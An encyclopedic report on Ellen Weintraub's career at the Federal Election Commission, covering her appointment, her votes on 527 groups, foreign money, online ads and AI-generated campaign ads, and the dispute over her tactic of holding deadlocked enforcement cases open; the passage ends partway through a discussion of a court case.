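# Ellen Weintraub: election lawyer, Federal Election Commissioner and four-time chair

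## From law school to the Federal Election Commission

Ellen L. Weintraub is an American election lawyer who served on the Federal Election Commission (FEC) from December 9, 2002, until early 2025. The FEC writes and enforces the rules on money in federal campaigns. President George W. Bush appointed her to one of the three seats that by custom go to Democrats. She chaired the commission in 2003, 2013, 2019 and 2025. Her only term ended in April 2007, but she stayed almost 18 more years because no successor took office. President Donald Trump removed her in a letter dated January 31, 2025. She made the letter public on February 6 and disputes its legality.

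### How the commission works

Congress created the FEC in 1974, after the Watergate scandal. The agency publishes data on campaign fundraising and spending, runs the public financing program for presidential candidates and enforces campaign finance law in civil cases, while the Justice Department prosecutes criminal violations. Six commissioners lead it, and no more than three may belong to the same party. Democrats and Republicans have usually held three seats each.

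At least four commissioners must agree before the FEC can do anything of substance, a requirement this report calls the four-vote rule. Garrett (2025), in *Federal Election Commission*, a briefing for the Congressional Research Service, lists the actions it covers: holding hearings, making or repealing rules, issuing advisory opinions, opening investigations, approving enforcement actions and audits, and going to court, even to defend the agency when someone sues it. With three members on each side, neither party can act without at least one vote from the other. The FEC's *Leadership and structure* page presents this as a way to encourage nonpartisan decisions. The rule also makes deadlock possible, most often as a vote of three to three. Garrett notes that election lawyers disagree about what a deadlock means. Some treat it as room to test the limits of the law, since the commission found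 no violation, and others regard the question as still open.

The threshold stays at four even when seats are empty, so a commission with fewer than four members, as now, has no quorum for its main business. Two Democrats remain, and on December 1, 2026, the Senate Rules Committee sent two Republican nominees to the full Senate (Greenwood, 2026, *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*).

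The president nominates commissioners and the Senate confirms them. Congress originally kept four of the six appointments for its own leaders, but the Supreme Court struck down that arrangement in *Buckley v. Valeo* in 1976. The leaders kept much of their influence informally. By tradition, they recommend people for their own party's seats, according to Fox News' *McCain Looks to Block FEC Appointment*. This is how a Republican president came to appoint a Democrat chosen by the Senate's Democratic leader.

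A commissioner may serve only one six-year term. Two terms expire on April 30 of every odd-numbered year, but the president does not have to nominate replacements on that schedule. A commissioner whose term has expired may remain as a holdover, with full powers, until a successor takes office.

The commissioners choose a chair and a vice chair each December for the following year. The two must come from different parties, and a member may hold the chair only once in a six-year term. Weintraub chaired once during her term and three times as a holdover after it expired. The chair has one vote, like every other commissioner. The magazine Mother Jones described the post as mostly ceremonial, with little power beyond the chance to be heard.

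### Ethics counsel, then party lawyer

Weintraub, a native New Yorker, graduated from Yale College and Harvard Law School and became a litigator at the New York firm Cahill Gordon & Reindel. She then moved to Washington and spent six years as counsel to the House Committee on Standards of Official Conduct, usually called the House ethics committee.

Her work there was more about explaining rules than punishing people who broke them. The Senate Rules Committee's official biography, *Vice Chair Ellen L. Weintraub*, describes her as focused on implementing the Ethics Reform Act of 1989 and later changes to the House Code of Official Conduct. She was editor in chief of the House Ethics Manual and a principal contributor to the Senate's. She also counseled members on investigations and often led the committee's public education and compliance work.

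The ethics committee, like the FEC, has equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. Weintraub made the comparison herself in an early interview, Roll Call's *Stepping Into the FEC Firestorm*, calling her years on an evenly split body carrying out a reform law "not a bad background" for the new job. The parallel is fair but limited, because she had been on the committee's staff and would be a voting member of the FEC.

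After working for the House, she joined the political law group at Perkins Coie, a firm with a large Democratic practice, and advised clients on federal and state campaign finance law, political ethics, nonprofit law and lobbying rules. Her own clients included the Democratic Senatorial Campaign Committee and its House counterpart, according to Fox News' *Bush Makes Deal on FEC Recess Appointment*. The firm also managed political action committees tied to John Kerry, Joe Lieberman, Richard Gephardt and other ambitious Democrats, as WORLD's *Fire with fire* reported when she was being considered for the FEC. In 1997, while at the firm, she served on the legal team that advised the Senate Rules Committee on the contested 1996 election of Mary Landrieu, a Louisiana Democrat.

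### The 2002 appointment

On March 27, 2002, Bush signed the Bipartisan Campaign Reform Act, better known as McCain-Feingold after its Senate sponsors, the Republican John McCain and the Democrat Russ Feingold. Its central aim was to stop national parties and federal candidates from raising and spending soft money, donations that fall outside the federal limits and the bans on corporate and union sources. The law left the details to the FEC on a tight schedule, with 90 days for the soft-money rules and 270 days for the rest, according to the agency's annual report for 2002.

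Karl Sandstrom, a Democrat still serving after his term expired in 2001, was the commissioner who mattered most during those months. He joined the three Republicans in a series of 4–2 votes on the new rules. McCain and his allies said those votes opened loopholes. Sandstrom and the Republicans answered that Congress had left them room to interpret the law, and that they were keeping the rules from reaching further than Congress intended.

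Tom Daschle, the Senate majority leader, recommended Weintraub for Sandstrom's seat in May. Senate Republicans were still angry about delays to their own last two FEC nominees, and WORLD reported that they planned to stall her nomination unless Democrats made concessions on others, including judicial nominations. It also reported that her husband, Bill Dauster, was Feingold's legislative director.

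In June, McCain wrote to Daschle and the Republican leader, Trent Lott, that he would hold up any package of nominations that left Weintraub out, according to Government Executive's *Campaign finance squabbles hold up Bush nominees in Senate* (2002). A Senate hold allows a single member to stall a nomination. Next TV's *McCain holds up Adelstein nomination* reported that he wanted assurances of Weintraub's confirmation before September. Mitch McConnell, the Kentucky Republican who led the opposition to the new campaign law, threatened to block Weintraub until Democrats advanced some of Bush's judicial nominees.

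The standoff ended on July 25, with nearly 100 of Bush's judicial and administrative nominations waiting. McCain lifted his hold, and the Senate confirmed 15 people at once, including four members of the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Deal with White House leads McCain to stop blocking Bush’s nominees*. In return, the White House promised Weintraub a recess appointment, a temporary appointment the president can make without a Senate vote while the chamber is away. McCain understood that a background check would take four to six weeks and that the appointment would follow in the August recess or, failing that, in October, "barring any unforeseen circumstances," according to Government Executive's *McCain releases hold on nominees* (2002).

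Weintraub was not appointed in August or October. Bush nominated her in November, in a list dated the 20th (The American Presidency Project, *Nominations Sent to the Senate*, 2002), but the full Senate did not act on the nomination. On December 5, the FEC finished most of its work on the new law. The White House (2002) announced her recess appointment the next day.

McCain was furious. According to the Los Angeles Times' *McCain Blasts Bush Over FEC Nominee*, he accused Bush of breaking a written promise and called the delay part of an "orchestrated and systematic undermining" of his law. "They flat-out broke their word," he said in Salon's *The righteous wrath of John McCain* (2002), a column firmly on his side. But in July he had told reporters that he had no written commitment, only word that the president approved. He may have received a written commitment later. Either way, the White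 House acknowledged an agreement to appoint her.

The White House attributed the delay to Weintraub. Ashley Snee, a spokeswoman, told Fox News that the nominee had raised issues that needed examination and that officials had resolved them by that Thursday. An anonymous administration official said the issues were possible conflicts of interest from her law practice and had proved groundless.

This explanation is plausible. A lawyer who had represented both of her party's congressional campaign committees would have had conflicts to check, and the July terms allowed for the unforeseen. But it explains the length of the delay better than it explains why the delay ended on the day the commission completed most of its rules. Any claim that someone slowed the appointment on purpose is an inference from that timing.

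The delay also probably hurt McCain less than it might seem. The 90 days for the soft-money rules had run out in late June, a month before he struck his deal, so even an August appointment would have come too late for those votes. Weintraub did miss the autumn's work, including a regulation adopted on December 5 that, according to McCain and groups such as Common Cause, would let federal candidates control unlimited soft money early in their campaigns. If she had voted with the other two Democrats, the 4–2 majority would have become a 3–3 deadlock. Under the four-vote rule, that would have blocked the regulation without replacing it with a stricter one, though with a statutory deadline approaching, the commissioners would presumably have had to bargain.

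Nobody could be sure how Weintraub would vote. Her supporters said she would favor stricter rules, but Roll Call called her "a bit of a blank slate" on campaign finance, with little in writing or on the public record. She told the newspaper that she had no list of regulations she wanted passed and meant to look at how the agency did business. "I've always been a compliance person," she said, and she thought the FEC should put its resources into compliance. She hoped the new law would survive the pending court challenges. McCain, who had worked so hard to get her onto the commission, would later attack her decisions.

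Weintraub took office on December 9. Nine days later her colleagues elected her chair for 2003 and Bradley Smith, a Republican law professor and critic of campaign finance regulation, vice chair (FEC, 2002). Because a recess appointment is temporary, Bush nominated her again on January 9, 2003. The Senate confirmed her by unanimous consent on March 18, together with Michael Toner, a former Republican National Committee lawyer whom Bush had also given a recess appointment. McCain had said in July that the two would move as a pair. According to the FEC's *Commissioners Weintraub and Toner Confirmed by Senate* (2003), both terms had begun in April 2001, so about a quarter of Weintraub's had passed before she took office.

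### The recusals

Conflicts of interest limited Weintraub's work at the commission, although the White House had called them groundless as an obstacle to her appointment. In 2004 Roll Call's *FEC Recusals Irk Watchdogs* examined 117 published enforcement cases and found that she had recused herself from at least 14, or about one in eight. Toner had recused himself from at least eight of about 200 cases, and the other four commissioners together had abstained only a handful of times.

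Much of the gap came from an ethics rule and the size of her old firm, Perkins Coie. During her first year she had to stay out of any case involving one of the firm's clients. After that the rule covered only matters she had worked on herself, but she said she would still sit out cases involving some clients whose campaigns she knew well. The cases she missed involved the New Democrat Network and the campaigns of Representative Nick Lampson, a Texas Democrat, and Senator Jim Talent, a Missouri Republican. She also sat out a request by Rory Reid, a Nevada official and the son of Senator Harry Reid, for an advisory opinion about raising soft money for his state party.

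The watchdog groups criticized the selection process rather than her conduct. Paul Sanford, a former FEC staff attorney who ran the group FEC Watch, said that commissioners deserved praise for stepping aside, but he objected to a process that kept producing commissioners who had to do so. Fred Wertheimer, president of the reform group Democracy 21, made the broader charge that parties and officeholders chose commissioners to protect their own interests. He backed a bill from McCain and Feingold that would have had administrative law judges hear enforcement cases.

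Weintraub replied that her recusals "never really made a difference" because no case had failed for want of her vote. That was the right test to apply to the tallies, since four votes are needed whether five or six commissioners take part, and a recusal therefore has the same effect on the count as a vote against acting. Sanford thought the test too narrow because a recused commissioner also can't argue her position, and her arguments might have changed a colleague's vote, an effect that can't be measured from the tallies.

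She was less defensive about her background. Few people knew this area of law, she said, and most of them had learned it by working for campaigns. The agency's staff had little such experience. "We know when respondents are blowing smoke at us," she said. She also rejected the idea that a lawyer owes a former client lifelong loyalty. She believed she could have judged the cases impartially, but had stepped aside because other people would have doubted it.

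## What she argued for and how she voted

Weintraub is known for wanting stricter rules on political money, but in her first big policy dispute she voted against stricter rules for 527 groups. These political organizations, named after a section of the tax code, could often raise unlimited sums in 2004.

### The 527 groups

After McCain-Feingold barred the national parties from taking soft money, large donors began giving it to 527 groups. America Coming Together and the Media Fund used the money to try to defeat Bush, while Progress for America supported the Republicans. If the FEC classed such a group as a "political committee," the group would have to register with the agency and could accept no more than $5,000 a year from each donor.

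A group becomes a political committee when it receives contributions or makes expenditures of more than $1,000 in a year. For over 20 years, the FEC had relied on a narrower test for independent groups, which looked for express advocacy, or explicit words such as "defeat Bush." In December 2003 the Supreme Court held in *McConnell v. FEC* that the Constitution did not require that test. Michael Toner, the Republican confirmed alongside Weintraub, and Scott Thomas, a Democrat, wanted to replace that test with one that would make a 527 group a political committee if it promoted, supported, attacked or opposed a federal candidate in its public communications.

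Toner and Thomas also wanted to change how committees active in both federal and state elections divided their costs, proposing that at least half the money be "hard," or raised within the federal limits. In the Committee on House Administration's *Hearing on Federal Election Commission and 527 Groups* (2004), Thomas explained how easily a group could manipulate the existing formula. It could give $1 to a federal candidate and $99 to a state one, avoid express advocacy, and pay for 99 percent of its overhead and general voter drives with soft money. America Coming Together had claimed a soft-money share of 98 percent.

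On May 13, 2004, the commission rejected the full plan 4–2 and deadlocked 3–3 on the cost-sharing part, according to Roll Call's *FEC Rejects New 527 Regulations*. Weintraub, then vice chair, voted against the full plan with fellow Democrat Danny McDonald and Republicans Bradley Smith and David Mason. She said it was "unprecedented" for the FEC to consider changing terms as basic as "expenditure" and "political committee" at that stage of an election. She added that she would not be rushed by people who saw "short-term political gain" in hurrying.

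McCain (2004), once her champion, said in *Sen. John McCain Testimony on FEC* that "Ms. Weintraub has no business looking at the election calendar." He said her job was to enforce existing law, which he believed already covered any group whose major purpose was to influence federal elections. He also called her an "apparatchik" of the Democrats, according to Almasi (2004) in *John McCain*, a commentary from a conservative group that enjoyed his turn against her. McCain wanted to replace the FEC with a three-member agency. At the same Senate hearing, Weintraub (2004), in *Opening Statement*, defended the commission's even split between the parties as protection against one party punishing the other.

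Thomas's objection was more practical. After rejecting the plan, the commission had unanimously agreed to give the FEC's general counsel the 90 extra days the counsel had requested. Thomas told the House committee that if a fire were starting in his house, he would not wait 90 days to call the fire department. He had warned before the commission voted that the climate for action was "never going to be better" and that delay would entrench the groups' practices.

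Timing alone can't explain the May vote. Toner and Thomas had offered to delay their plan until January 1, 2005, after the 2004 campaigns, and a majority still rejected it. Weintraub's other objections, which she gave the House committee a week later, were stronger.

Her most important argument was that Congress had already decided how to deal with 527 groups. In 2000, and again in 2002, it had required them to disclose their finances to the Internal Revenue Service. A Senate bill to make most of them political committees had not become law. If the FEC adopted that policy, she said, it would "substantially nullify the law" Congress had passed. She gave weight to a letter from 128 House members saying that they had not intended McCain-Feingold to have this effect. John Mica, a Florida Republican, noticed that the signers all seemed to be Democrats and asked whether a letter from 120 Republicans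 would influence her. "It might," she replied, but she doubted he could find 120 who had voted for the law.

She also complained that the plan left key terms undefined, including "major purpose," so groups would not know how to comply. She feared that stricter rules would push money toward nonprofits organized under section 501(c) of the tax code, which did not have to disclose their donors. Political operatives had testified that they would move their money to such groups.

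Thomas answered that the disclosure laws had not changed the 1970s definition of a political committee, which the FEC still had a duty to apply. Smith had evidence for the opposing view. In January 2003, four groups that favored tighter rules, including Common Cause and Democracy 21, had told the IRS that organizations avoiding express advocacy "were no longer required to register" with the FEC. The groups disliked that interpretation but acknowledged it, so Weintraub was right that the plan would have changed an established practice.

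McCain was partly right too, because existing law reached at least some 527 groups without a new rule. In December 2006 three of them, including the MoveOn.org Voter Fund and Swift Boat Veterans for Truth, agreed to pay almost $630,000 in total to settle FEC findings that they should have registered in 2004. The commission still declined to single out 527 groups by regulation, and after a court demanded a fuller explanation, it gave one in *Political Committee Status* (2007).

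On August 19, 2004, the commission again rejected a broad plan 4–2, then adopted narrower rules by the same margin, effective the following January. If a group told donors that any of their money would support or oppose a particular federal candidate, that money would count as a contribution and fall under the $5,000 limit. Political committees active in both federal and state elections would have to pay at least half of their overhead and general voter-drive costs with hard money.

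Both dissenters, Thomas and McDonald, were Democrats, so Weintraub joined three Republicans to provide the fourth vote, as her predecessor, Karl Sandstrom, had done in 2002. "I think we have done something huge," she said in the Los Angeles Times' *FEC Rules to Restrict Nonparty Groups' Funds*. Thomas called it "tinkering" in The New York Sun's *FEC Puts Limits on Third-Party Election Donations*. He said groups would only have to ask for money to defeat "Bush's policies" instead of Bush. McDonald wanted to wait until after the election. Bush's campaign sued, complaining that the FEC had issued rules on "two collateral matters" and avoided the main question, according to the FEC's summary of the case.

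The August vote makes her concern about timing more believable, since she accepted new rules that would take effect after the election. But the plan postponed in May would have started on the same date, and the August rules differed from it in substance.

EMILY's List, a group that backs Democratic women who support abortion rights, sued over the narrower rules in January 2005. In September 2009 a federal appeals court struck down the rule on solicitations and the main cost-sharing rules. According to the FEC (2009), the court held that independent nonprofits could spend unlimited money on their own political activity, even if they also gave limited donations to candidates. All three judges agreed that the FEC had exceeded its authority under the statute, though one thought the court had no need to decide the constitutional question. The FEC deleted the rules in *Funds Received in Response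 to Solicitations* (2010).

The court found these rules too strict, though reformers had called them too weak. The broader plan would probably have done no better before the same judges, although a court in 2005, closer in time to *McConnell*, might have viewed both more favorably. Weintraub was right to worry about the First Amendment and the limits of the statute, but her own compromise did not fully address those concerns.

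### Same-sex spouses

The commission faced a clearer statutory limit in 2013, during Weintraub's second year as chair. FEC rules let each member of a married couple give a candidate the full legal amount, even if only one of them has an income. Dan Winslow, a Republican running for the Senate in Massachusetts, asked whether this applied to married same-sex couples. In April the FEC said it did not, because the federal Defense of Marriage Act restricted the word "spouse" to opposite-sex couples.

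The Supreme Court struck down that definition in June, in *United States v. Windsor*. Winslow and the Democratic Senatorial Campaign Committee went back to the FEC, and in July the commissioners unanimously agreed that same-sex couples married under state law were spouses for campaign finance purposes. There was no real partisan dispute over the question, and commissioners who disagreed about much else could interpret the rule the same way once the definition was gone.

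### Foreign shareholders

Weintraub took a much bolder approach to a statute in 2016. Federal law bars foreign nationals from spending money on American elections, directly or indirectly. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Supreme Court allowed corporations to spend unlimited amounts of their own money on elections, provided they act independently of candidates. Weintraub argued in a New York Times op-ed that the foreign-spending ban and the ruling had to be read together.

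She began with the Court's description of corporations as "associations of citizens." If a corporation's right to spend comes from its shareholders' rights, she reasoned, then limits on the shareholders must also apply to the corporation. Many American companies have some foreign shareholders. Such companies are "an inseparable mix of citizens and noncitizens," she wrote in a passage reproduced by Election Law Blog, and so, "arguably," they may not spend at all. She applied the same reasoning to federal contractors who own shares, since the law also bars them from contributing. Under this reasoning, most publicly traded companies probably could not spend.

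Weintraub herself called this a "provocative thesis" when she opened an FEC forum on foreign money that June. Its best support is the word "indirectly." The Intercept's *Foreign Money Is Flowing Into U.S. Elections, Alito's Lying Lips Notwithstanding* (2016) pointed out that the money in a corporate treasury belongs to the shareholders. A company that spends it is therefore in some sense spending their money.

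The inference is still weak. If the company's rights come from its shareholders, the American shareholders' rights ought to count too, and it isn't obvious why one foreigner with a single share should cancel the rights of thousands of citizens. The *Citizens United* majority also stressed the public's interest in hearing speech, whoever the speaker is. The justices left open whether the government could act against foreign influence, but when they noted that the law before them was not aimed at foreign money, they referred to companies funded "predominately" by foreign shareholders. The FEC had long let even the American subsidiaries of foreign companies take part in some elections, if the money was earned in the United States and Americans made the decisions.

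Critics also objected to the project itself. A rebuttal on Election Law Blog said that her "zero-tolerance standard" rested on "fatal legal errors" and questioned whether a federal officer should try to "blunt" a First Amendment ruling against her own agency. The second complaint seems overstated, because a regulator may look for what the law still allows after a ruling. But announcing an aim to blunt the ruling does invite suspicion about how the regulator then interprets it.

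Weintraub was less absolute when she discussed an actual rule. She suggested a possible ceiling of 20 percent foreign ownership for companies that wanted to spend on elections, according to The Intercept (2016). That ceiling is easier to defend as policy than the ceiling of zero that her theory implies, because a large foreign stake could plausibly bring influence, while scattered foreign investors usually have little say in what a company does.

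This position was somewhat at odds with the one she took in 2004, when she refused to do by regulation what Congress had declined to do by law. She could answer that *Citizens United* had changed the meaning of the old ban, and that Congress had never considered and rejected her reading of it. Even so, she was now asking the commission to base a very large change on a few words of statute.

She drafted a motion for new rules on money from foreigners and government contractors, but the FEC never adopted her theory. Seattle acted on it in January 2020, barring election spending by companies in which one foreign investor owned at least 1 percent, or foreign investors together owned at least 5 percent. In an op-ed reposted by the blog Disqus Refugees, Weintraub wrote that the law "gives life to a theory I put forward in 2016." In December 2023, a federal judge blocked a Minnesota law with the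 same thresholds, finding that it probably violated the First Amendment. That ruling does not decide whether every such law is valid, but it went against the idea that a small foreign stake is enough to bar a company's election spending.

### Online ads and microtargeting

Facebook disclosed in September 2017 that accounts linked to Russia had bought about $100,000 in ads on its platform. Weintraub pressed the FEC to revive a stalled effort, begun in 2011, to clarify the rules for notices that identify who paid for an online political ad. The commissioners agreed to take new public comments and published two competing drafts in 2018, but did not adopt a final rule until December 2022.

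The rule took effect in March 2023. It covers ads that someone pays to place on another person's website, app or advertising platform. If the full notice would take up more than a quarter of the ad, the advertiser may use a shorter one with a link or another way to reach the rest. The rule improved disclosure, but it was poorly suited to the problem that had revived the effort. It requires notices mainly on ads by political committees and ads that expressly support or oppose a candidate, and many of the Russian ads dealt with divisive subjects such as race and immigration without expressly supporting or opposing anyone.

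The Institute for Free Speech, which Bradley Smith founded after leaving the FEC, doubted that ad rules were the right tool against foreign interference. Its analyst Baiocco (2021), in *The Truth About Microtargeting And Political Speech*, noted that foreign spending on political ads was already a crime and that foreign actors in 2016 had mainly used ordinary social media posts. These are good reasons not to expect much security from notices on ads, but they are less persuasive as objections to notices in general, since voters may also want to know which Americans are paying.

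By 2019 Weintraub was more worried about who saw the ads. Microtargeting uses personal data, such as voter registration records and online behavior, to show an ad to a narrow group. In a Washington Post op-ed that November, she urged the platforms to stop offering it for political ads. She argued that campaigns could use it to spread lies to receptive people without scrutiny from a wider audience, and that it "may be undermining the united character of our United States," as quoted in MediaPost's *Web Platforms Should Ban 'Microtargeted' Political Ads, FEC Chair Says*.

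She wanted to limit targeting rather than end it. Her rule of thumb was that advertisers should go "no more than one political level below the election," according to the Columbia Political Review (2019). In a city council election, for example, a campaign could target a council district but not a handpicked set of voters within it. Because she was asking private companies to change what they sold, rather than proposing an FEC regulation, she avoided the four-vote rule and most of the constitutional difficulty.

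Baiocco opposed limits on targeting because he thought it helps people speak to those who care. A small advocacy group can find potential members without paying to reach everyone else, and a candidate can talk about a policy that matters to one community. He argued in *Benefits of Microtargeting To Free Speech And Democracy* (2021) that ads for a mass audience often lack substance and aim for an emotional response. He also thought that legal limits would be unconstitutional, and he compared controlling speech in the name of official truth and national unity to the methods of authoritarian governments. That comparison fits a government ban much better than it fits Weintraub's request to the platforms.

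She dismissed the argument from cost, writing on Twitter that child labor, dumping sewage into rivers and fraud were cost-effective too, according to the Washington Examiner. She did not address the point that cheap advertising matters most to candidates without much money. Brookings' *Twitter's ban on political advertisements hurts our democracy* made that point and proposed publishing information about targeted ads instead, so that opponents could answer them with the same tools. This would deal with much of the secrecy Weintraub complained about, but the remedy would work only if opponents noticed a misleading ad among thousands and had the money to reach the same people in time.

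Facebook kept microtargeting, but Google announced later that November that it would limit the targeting of election ads to age, gender, location down to the postal code, and the subject of the page where an ad appeared. This was a substantial restriction, though it still allowed finer targeting than her rule usually would.

### Artificial intelligence in campaign ads

In June 2023 the FEC deadlocked on a request from Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, for rules on deceptive campaign ads made with AI. Roll Call reported in *Group pushing FEC on deepfake ads submitting new petition* (2023) that the group tried again on July 13. In August the commissioners, including Weintraub, voted unanimously to seek public comment. The petition relied on an existing ban on "fraudulent misrepresentation," which forbids a candidate to falsely claim to speak for an opponent or another party in a damaging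 way. Public Citizen wanted the FEC to specify that deliberately deceptive AI content could violate the ban. Sean Cooksey, the Republican who chaired the commission in 2024, thought the FEC lacked statutory authority to do so. A law firm whose comment he cited argued that the provision "is not a general false statements prohibition."

In May 2024 the chair of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed requiring television and radio stations to disclose when political ads contained AI-generated material. Cooksey objected that this would intrude on the FEC's authority. Weintraub wrote to the FCC in support, arguing that no single agency had the jurisdiction or capacity to deal with the whole problem. The FCC formally proposed the rule that July but had not adopted it when its chair left office in January 2025.

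On September 19, 2024, the FEC voted 5–1 not to write new AI rules, according to Torchinsky and Roberts in *FEC Issues No New Rulemaking in the use of AI*. It also approved an interpretive rule, a statement of how it reads existing law, which two Democrats and two Republicans had sponsored without Weintraub. The FEC (2024) explained that the ban was "technology neutral," so it already applied to fraud committed with AI, and that the commission would judge particular uses case by case. This gave Public Citizen part of what it wanted. But the commission did not settle whether a campaign breaks the law when it fakes a video of an opponent without pretending to speak for that opponent, the case many people worry about most. The position remains in place because the two commissioners now serving cannot replace it, and they also cannot open an enforcement case under it.

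## The dispute over her tactics and public statements

By 2019 Weintraub had spent about a decade watching enforcement cases fail on tied votes. The commission needs four votes to act, and her Republican colleagues had used that rule to stop the cases. She began using it to push cases into court, because she thought the courts were more likely than her colleagues to enforce the law. At first she refused to vote to defend the agency when complainants sued it. In 2021 she pressed her allies to go further and keep open the files of cases that had already failed. Her critics say this deceived judges.

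### From a complaint to a courtroom

Anyone may file a complaint with the FEC, and the accused then has 15 days to answer. The general counsel's staff write a report recommending whether the commissioners should find "reason to believe" that someone broke the law. If four commissioners vote for that finding, an investigation opens. The staff's preliminary work sometimes takes almost two years and the report another year, according to *Brief of Amici Curiae Institute for Free Speech* (Smith, 2026), a court filing by former Republican commissioner Bradley Smith and the group he founded.

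If the vote fails, the commissioners normally vote to close the file. The FEC then notifies both sides and publishes the votes. Until that happens, confidentiality rules keep the votes secret.

A complainant can sue the FEC for dismissing a complaint or for failing to act on it within 120 days. The commission also needs four votes to defend the suit. If a judge rules against the agency, it has 30 days to comply, and if it doesn't, the complainant may sue the alleged violator directly. Otherwise, only the FEC can bring civil cases under the campaign finance law.

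A complaint against Heritage Action for America, a conservative advocacy group, shows how the tactic worked. The Campaign Legal Center, which favors stricter enforcement, filed the complaint in October 2018, accusing Heritage Action of failing to name donors who had paid for election spending. By February 2021 the center had heard nothing, and it sued the FEC for failing to act (*Heritage Action for America v. Federal Election Commission*, U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2023).

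That April, two Democrats and an independent voted to find reason to believe the allegation, and three Republicans did not. A vote the same day to close the file also split 3–3, so the result stayed secret. The FEC never appeared in court.

On March 25, 2022, Judge Timothy Kelly ruled that the agency had unlawfully failed to act and gave it 30 days to act. Thirteen days later, the commissioners held two more votes on the allegation, which failed 3–2 and 3–1, and two on closing the file, which tied. Nobody told the judge about these votes, and on May 3 he found that the FEC had not complied. Two days later, the center sued Heritage Action.

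### Her reason and the Republicans' objection

Weintraub's reason was a line of decisions by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. A complainant can normally ask a judge to review a dismissal, but the court had held that judges could not review one based on "prosecutorial discretion," an agency's freedom to decide which cases are worth pursuing. After a tied vote, the commissioners who voted against enforcement write the explanation that counts as the agency's. Three commissioners could therefore stop a case and, by citing discretion, keep a court from reviewing their reasons.

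In The New York Times' *Democrats' Improbable New F.E.C. Strategy* (2021), Paul Ryan of Common Cause called these the "magic words." Republican commissioners had recently used them in dismissing a case about the $130,000 payment to Stormy Daniels, the pornographic actress who said she had had a relationship with Trump. The watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington argued in *FEC's failure to enforce the law must be able to be challenged* that the decisions gave a partisan minority a "superpower" to kill any case.

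Judges also disagreed about this when the full appeals court declined to reconsider one of the decisions. Neomi Rao, joined by three colleagues, wrote that courts cannot review an agency's enforcement discretion, and Patricia Millett dissented (Rao and Millett, 2022).

Keeping a file open avoided the problem, because without a dismissal there was no official explanation for a court to defer to, only an agency that seemed to have done nothing. If the agency also failed to appear in court, the complainant would probably win by default. Adav Noti, a former FEC lawyer at the Campaign Legal Center, had explained a simpler version of this strategy in 2019, in an article that the center excerpted as *Elections Commission Chief Uses the “Nuclear Option” to Rescue the Agency*. He said that courts should find violations more often if the government stopped defending itself. He later called the strategy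 "a desperate cry for help," The New York Times reported. Noti was not a neutral observer, since his organization brought several of the lawsuits.

Weintraub said she was using "the small amount of leverage" she had. She thought the law had "a better shot" with judges, though she did not assume they would agree with her.

The Republican commissioners Allen Dickerson, Sean Cooksey and James Trainor replied in May 2022. They said that for years commissioners on both sides had voted to close the file after a tie and to defend the agency if someone sued. Their colleagues had now refused to close eight cases more than a year after final votes on the merits. They accused those colleagues of "weaponizing a nominal housekeeping act" to make finished work look as if it had never begun.

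Smith makes a good argument that it is unfair for a commissioner to hold a case open for new colleagues, just as no appellate judge would delay a decision until a colleague died or retired in the hope of a different result. The Republicans also could not correct the judge's impression themselves, because they lacked the four votes to send lawyers to court and the law imposes fines for breaching confidentiality.

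Weintraub was within her rights to vote against defending a suit, since a voting requirement means little if commissioners can't withhold their votes. She also had a fair complaint that three votes could both end a case and shield that result from review.

The secrecy is much harder to justify. It is reasonable to ask courts to check the commission, but they need to know what it has done. In another case, a judge refused to infer a hidden vote from redacted records because she believed that the FEC publicly announced its votes. In the Heritage Action case, the agency had voted within the time the judge allowed, but he did not know this, so he authorized a lawsuit that Heritage Action then had to defend against.

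### What the courts decided

District judges disagreed about whether a tied vote closed a case. In July 2023 Judge Carl Nichols ruled for Heritage Action, holding that a tie on whether there was reason to believe a violation had occurred amounted to a dismissal, and that the FEC had broken the law by not disclosing it. He also threw out the center's suit against the group. The FEC's lawyers had argued that the case stayed open until a separate vote closed it. Two months later another judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2023) essentially agreed with the FEC's lawyers in a case involving the American Action Network.

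In October 2024, the D.C. Circuit gave each side part of what it wanted in a case about 45Committee, a group accused of failing to register as a political committee. A court had ruled against the FEC by default in November 2021. The commission then voted on the complaint within its 30-day deadline, 3–2 with one abstention, but the vote became public only after the Campaign Legal Center had sued the group.

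Chief Judge Srinivasan (2024), in *Campaign Legal Center v. 45Committee, Inc*, wrote that a failed vote does not dismiss a complaint. Dismissal requires either four votes to find no reason to believe or a separate majority vote to dismiss. This supported Weintraub's side on the status of an open file. But the court also held that an agency ordered to act on a neglected complaint complies by holding a vote, even if the vote fails, so the private suit could not proceed. The court did not decide whether keeping failed votes secret is lawful, the question on which Nichols had ruled against the FEC.

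In January 2025 the court upheld the dismissal of the Heritage Action suit on similar grounds, according to Jones Day (2025), the firm that represented the group. The two rulings took away most of the tactic's value. An open file could still get a complainant into court, but the FEC could block a private suit by voting again, even if no commissioner changed their vote.

The gun-safety group Giffords filed complaints against the National Rifle Association (NRA) with the FEC in 2018 and sued the agency in 2019. The FEC did defend this suit, though it lacked a quorum for 16 months of 2019 and 2020. In February 2021 the commissioners voted 3–2 to find reason to believe the NRA had broken the law, one vote short of the four required, and a motion to close the file failed 2–3. That September a judge ordered the FEC to act within 30 days. He later found that it had not, and Giffords sued the NRA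 in November.

In 2024, the NRA tried to undo the orders that had allowed Giffords to sue. Supporting the NRA, the Justice Department (2026) accused a "partisan bloc" of commissioners of unlawfully hiding votes to help private groups sue disfavored opponents. The department was part of the administration that had removed Weintraub, but its complaint about secrecy had some support in Nichols's ruling. On September 4, 2026, the appeals court dismissed the appeal because the NRA had never become a party to the original case (Wilkins, 2026, *Giffords v. Federal Election Commission*). The court did not decide whether the department's accusation was right, and the orders remained in place.

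The court has also reconsidered the rule that prompted the tactic. In May 2021 the commissioners split 3–3 on complaints against Senator Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, and a super PAC, a group that can raise unlimited money for independent spending. This time they closed the file, and End Citizens United, a group that supports tighter campaign finance rules, sued. The FEC did not appear until March 2024, according to End Citizens United (2024), but the super PAC joined the case and defended the dismissal, so the suit was contested even without the agency.

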